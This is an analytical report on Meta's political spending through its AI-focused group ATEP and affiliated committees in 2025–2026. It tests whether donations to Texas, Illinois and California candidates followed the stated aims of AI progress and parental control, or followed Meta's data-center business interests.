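Few critics object to parents having more control. Critics disagree with Meta about whether that control should add to companies' legal duties or replace them. An app-store law is compatible with either approach. The Texas law protects companies from liability only for honest mistakes in age ratings, not for harm caused by an app's design, so states can still sue Meta or regulate its chatbots.

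So far, Meta has asked lawmakers for a rule that mostly binds other companies, and has accepted binding duties on its own apps only to settle a lawsuit. It introduced its chatbot controls without a court order, but did so after the Reuters report and while an FTC inquiry was open. This suggests Meta prefers parental controls to legal duties but will accept both under pressure.

Meta's lobbying in a state considering both an app-store bill and a chatbot bill would be better evidence. Critics would have a much weaker case if Meta supported both bills or proposed workable changes to the chatbot bill, but they would largely be right if it supported the app-store bill and tried to defeat the chatbot bill. Meta could also voluntarily offer the settlement's protections in New Mexico and other places that did not sign it.

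## Whether the money followed the stated aims

Meta says ATEP used its money to support candidates of both parties who shared the group's three aims. The other main explanation is that the spending served Meta's business, which depends on building data centers and would benefit from lighter regulation.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap. Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models, so an official who makes them easier to build helps Meta and arguably advances AI as well. None of the three aims mentions data centers, but Meta's listed political priorities include policies that "make it possible to build and maintain the physical infrastructure" of its services. Support for candidates of both parties is also consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

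The choice of states is slightly more useful for judging what guided ATEP's spending. If the three aims guided it, ATEP would have spent money wherever legislators were about to make important decisions on AI or children, whether or not Meta owned anything there. If Meta's business interests guided it, ATEP would have favored states where the company has data centers or faces legislation that would cost it money. Meta openly uses a similar business test for its separate federal PAC, which considers the size of the company's presence in a state or congressional district.

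The choice of candidates is a better test of whether the money followed the three aims. A group devoted to those aims would look for people with a record on AI or parental control, and would sometimes support one who also wanted stricter duties for Meta. If the group instead served Meta's business, it would avoid that person, and it might also help officials who have no say over AI or child-safety laws but have power over Meta's taxes or buildings.

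The explanations also lead to different expectations about the advertisements, though less sharply. At the launch, Meta's spokesperson listed "advocating for AI progress" as an aim. Advocacy normally means making a case to the public, so one would expect at least some of the advertisements to mention AI. If the group only wanted friendly officials, it would run whatever advertisement won votes, whether or not it mentioned AI.

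### Deposits, transfers and refunds

Meta gave ATEP $45 million on September 24, 2025, the day after the launch, according to filings collected in *California*, a page in ProPublica's database of 527 groups. That deposit alone put ATEP tenth in the country in the ranking of contributions over two years in ProPublica's *527 Explorer*, level with the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, the party's national organization for electing state legislators.

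The Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, the two groups meant to spend ATEP's money on Republican and Democratic races, started reporting to the IRS in November 2025 but had no income until 2026 and came to public attention that February. A separate group for each party makes sense in primaries, where a Republican voter might distrust a message from an organization that also helps Democrats.

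| Date | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | Meta pays ATEP | $45 million |
| February 17, 2026 | ATEP makes two payments | about $2 million each |
| January to March 2026 | Forge the Future Project's income | $2.75 million |
| January to March 2026 | Forge the Future Project's spending | $1.36 million |
| January to March 2026 | Making Our Tomorrow's income | $2.75 million |
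| January to March 2026 | Making Our Tomorrow's spending | $694,332 |
| July and August 2026 | ATEP makes two refunds to Meta | $22 million in total |

The February payments almost certainly went to the two partisan groups. Together they received $5.5 million that quarter, and ProPublica's rounded total for ATEP's gifts to other political organizations is $6 million. The equal split supports Meta's promise to work with both parties, although by the end of March the Republican group had spent about twice as much as the Democratic one.

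State filings name Meta, rather than ATEP, as the donor. Illinois campaign finance records list one contribution to Making Our Tomorrow, $750,000 from Meta on February 12. In Texas, the Forge the Future Project reported receiving $1.365 million from Meta that month. It is unclear whether Meta paid the state committees directly or the committees reported Meta as the original source of money that passed through ATEP.

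ATEP refunded nearly half of Meta's deposit, leaving $23 million. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarized the October 16 New York Times report that revealed the refunds. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" but declined to give reasons.

The Times had put Meta's total commitment at $65 million, including $20 million for the company's California group. That group refunded $3 million in August. Meta took back $25 million in total from the two groups, leaving $40 million, of which ATEP's share was $23 million.

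The refunds don't fit Meta's explanation well. If state laws threatened the country's lead over China, a group formed to protect that lead had good reason to keep its money for the general election in November. But the refunds don't fit the business explanation much better, since Meta still wanted data centers and lighter regulation in August. The partisan groups had spent only about $2 million by the end of March, so ATEP may have had more money than it could use.

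Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also reportedly canceled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the rival AI network. This makes an industry-wide cause more plausible, such as doubts about whether AI money was winning elections. However, Meta took back only 15 percent of its deposit in California, compared with 49 percent from ATEP. California had passed several of the laws that directly bind Meta, so the difference slightly favors the business explanation, though campaigns there are also unusually expensive.

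### Texas

Meta's partisan groups spent about $1.8 million on the March 2026 primaries in Texas and Illinois. This was most of what they reported spending nationally in the first quarter, although the IRS forms can omit some independent spending.

The Forge the Future Project supported only Republicans in Texas, where that party controls the legislature. Waltens, in *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries*, used the group's state filings to work out how much it spent on each candidate:

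| Candidate | Office | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | about $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | about $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | about $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | about $152,000 |
| Eight incumbents | State House | about $215,000 in total |

The largest sum, 40 percent of the group's Texas spending, went to the comptroller's race and is the hardest to explain by the three aims. The comptroller collects the state's taxes and keeps its accounts, and has no vote on AI or child-safety bills. Under Texas tax law, however, the comptroller certifies which data centers are exempt from state sales tax, and the exemption is valuable to a company that buys expensive computers for its data centers. Meta could argue that cheaper data centers help the United States stay ahead in AI, but a group choosing candidates mainly for their views on AI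 laws or parental control probably would not spend so much on this office.

Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, and The Texas Tribune reported that state and local officials had clashed over regulating them because of the state's water shortage. The leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centers a priority for the 2027 session. Waltens added that lawmakers were expected to return to AI regulation, so Texas suited the first two aims as well as Meta's business.

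Texas was a less obvious choice for the third aim, because it had already passed the app-store law that Meta wanted, and in early 2026 the dispute over that law was in the courts. Meta might still have wanted to protect the legislators who had passed it. The eight House members were in office when it passed, but their votes would support this explanation only if they backed the law more strongly than the Republicans Meta did not help.

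According to the Houston Chronicle report quoted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026), the first advertisements appeared on a Friday in late February. The one for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education but did not mention AI or data centers.

Campaign advertisements usually focus on what voters already like, and AI was not popular. The Texas Tribune noted that most voters in polls were skeptical of AI and opposed data centers in their communities, and that most advertisements from AI-funded groups in congressional races did not mention AI. The Hancock advertisement is therefore weak evidence about why Meta chose him. It does show that this part of the campaign did not advocate for AI progress in any ordinary sense, because voters would have learned nothing about AI from it.

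Meta's involvement in Texas was clear from the name the group registered there, "Forge the Future Project with Meta", whereas the AI-funded committees in the state's congressional races had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. But Meta did not publish a list of the Texas laws it wanted, according to Waltens, so voters who noticed the company's name still had to guess what it hoped to gain.

### Illinois

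In Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature, Making Our Tomorrow spent $561,032 between February 18 and March 9, all of it paid to the consulting firm Progressive Campaign Solutions. The committee's chair was Brian Rice, the Meta vice president who gave the formal statement at ATEP's launch, so the company's policy department was close to decisions about which candidates to support.

Most of the money supported two candidates for open seats in the state House. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026) reported $230,000 for Paul Kendrick in the 12th District and $172,000 for Adam Braun in the 13th. Kendrick had worked in the Obama White House and for Governor JB Pritzker's campaign. Braun had lobbied for DraftKings, the sports-betting company.

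Neither candidate was a sitting legislator, so Meta had no current voting record on AI or child safety to judge them by. It could have used interviews or questionnaires instead, but it published none. Braun's other main supporter was DraftKings, which objects to the state's high taxes on betting. It spent $468,000 supporting him and attacking one of his opponents, James O'Brien. Two companies with different complaints about Illinois had picked the same candidate, which suggests that general sympathy for business was part of his appeal.

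Their results were very different:

| Candidate | District | Share of vote | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick | 12th | 47.54% | 1st of 4 |
| Adam Braun | 13th | 10.95% | 4th of 5 |

These figures come from the Chicago Board of Elections' unofficial count, published two weeks after the vote. Kendrick had twice the share of his nearest rival. The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*, a local report from the morning after, also reports that he won easily. It describes Demi Palecek's victory in Braun's district as a bit of a surprise. Meta and DraftKings together spent about $640,000 on that race, in which Braun received 2,915 votes.

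Illinois legislators passed an AI safety law in 2026, too early for anyone elected that year to stop it. Its outside audits do not begin until 2028, however, so legislators who take office in January 2027 could vote to weaken or delay them. That possibility would have made Illinois worth Meta's attention under either explanation. Meta also has a data center in DeKalb, about 60 miles west of Chicago.

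Miller reported that Meta promised to keep its Illinois campaign positive. DraftKings started more harshly, and its committee was still sending negative mail in the last days before the primary. Meta accounted for about a tenth of the $5.5 million that outside groups had spent on state races by then, while DraftKings alone had spent $2.6 million.

### Inferring motive from spending

Meta's statement that it expects nothing in return for its contributions can be true even if the business explanation is correct. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI-funded groups in congressional races support people who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." A company that uses this strategy does not need to ask its candidates for anything, because it benefits when they vote as they would have anyway.

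Roberts was describing other groups, but his point also limits what anyone can learn from the later votes of the candidates Meta backed. If Kendrick opposes a strict AI bill in 2027, that would not show that Meta's money changed his mind. It also would not show whether Meta chose him for the country's sake or its own, because his vote would be the same in either case.

The money can also influence politicians who never received any. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, told the Tribune that policymakers in general would probably listen to an industry that spends heavily, and might be afraid to anger it. Miller made a similar point about Illinois. Legislators dislike facing primary opponents, and would dislike it more if a wealthy company could back one. Meta's positive campaign did not threaten anyone directly, but incumbents could see how much the company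 was able to spend.

Spending records are much better evidence of priorities than of motives. They show that Meta's groups put more into the race for Texas comptroller than into any other contest in the two states, but not which candidates Meta considered and rejected. Those decisions would be more revealing. If Meta had turned down a strong supporter of AI who wanted to restrict data centers, for example, that would be good evidence for the business explanation.

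The third aim, parental control, has the weakest visible connection to the spending. Nothing known about the Illinois candidates or the Hancock advertisement connects them with it, and the House incumbents in Texas are linked to it only because they were serving when the app-store law passed. Meta may have considered the subject when it chose whom to support, but it is hard to find a race in which parental control clearly determined that choice.

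### Other states and the November elections

Anastasakos reported that Meta's groups were most active in primaries in states considering AI legislation or data center moratoriums. The AI legislation fits either explanation, but the moratoriums matter more directly to a company that builds data centers than to a campaign about children's apps.

The clearest results from November are in California, where Meta spent through other groups. In *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, Wolffe (2026) found that almost all the legislative candidates favored by new technology-funded committees won. One of these committees, California Leads, spent $17 million, mostly from Meta and Google, on moderate Democrats running against more progressive ones. Meta's own California group also spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee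 for governor.

In one California Assembly race, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Ada Briceño, a labor leader, and promoting her Democratic rival Mark Pulido, who won the seat. Meta, Google, Airbnb and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen supplied most of that money. This spending doesn't count toward ATEP's record, but it suggests that Meta was willing to fund a much more aggressive campaign in its home state than the one it ran in Illinois.

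The national tallies of AI money after the election cover groups other than ATEP. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cited a count of $79 million spent on 68 US House and Senate seats, mainly by Leading the Future and a rival network with backing from Anthropic. Leading the Future also spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor, who lost a congressional primary in New York. ATEP was set up for state races, so these results should not be attributed to it.

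According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. If ATEP was meant partly to make data centers easier to build, friendly state officials could solve only part of Meta's problem.
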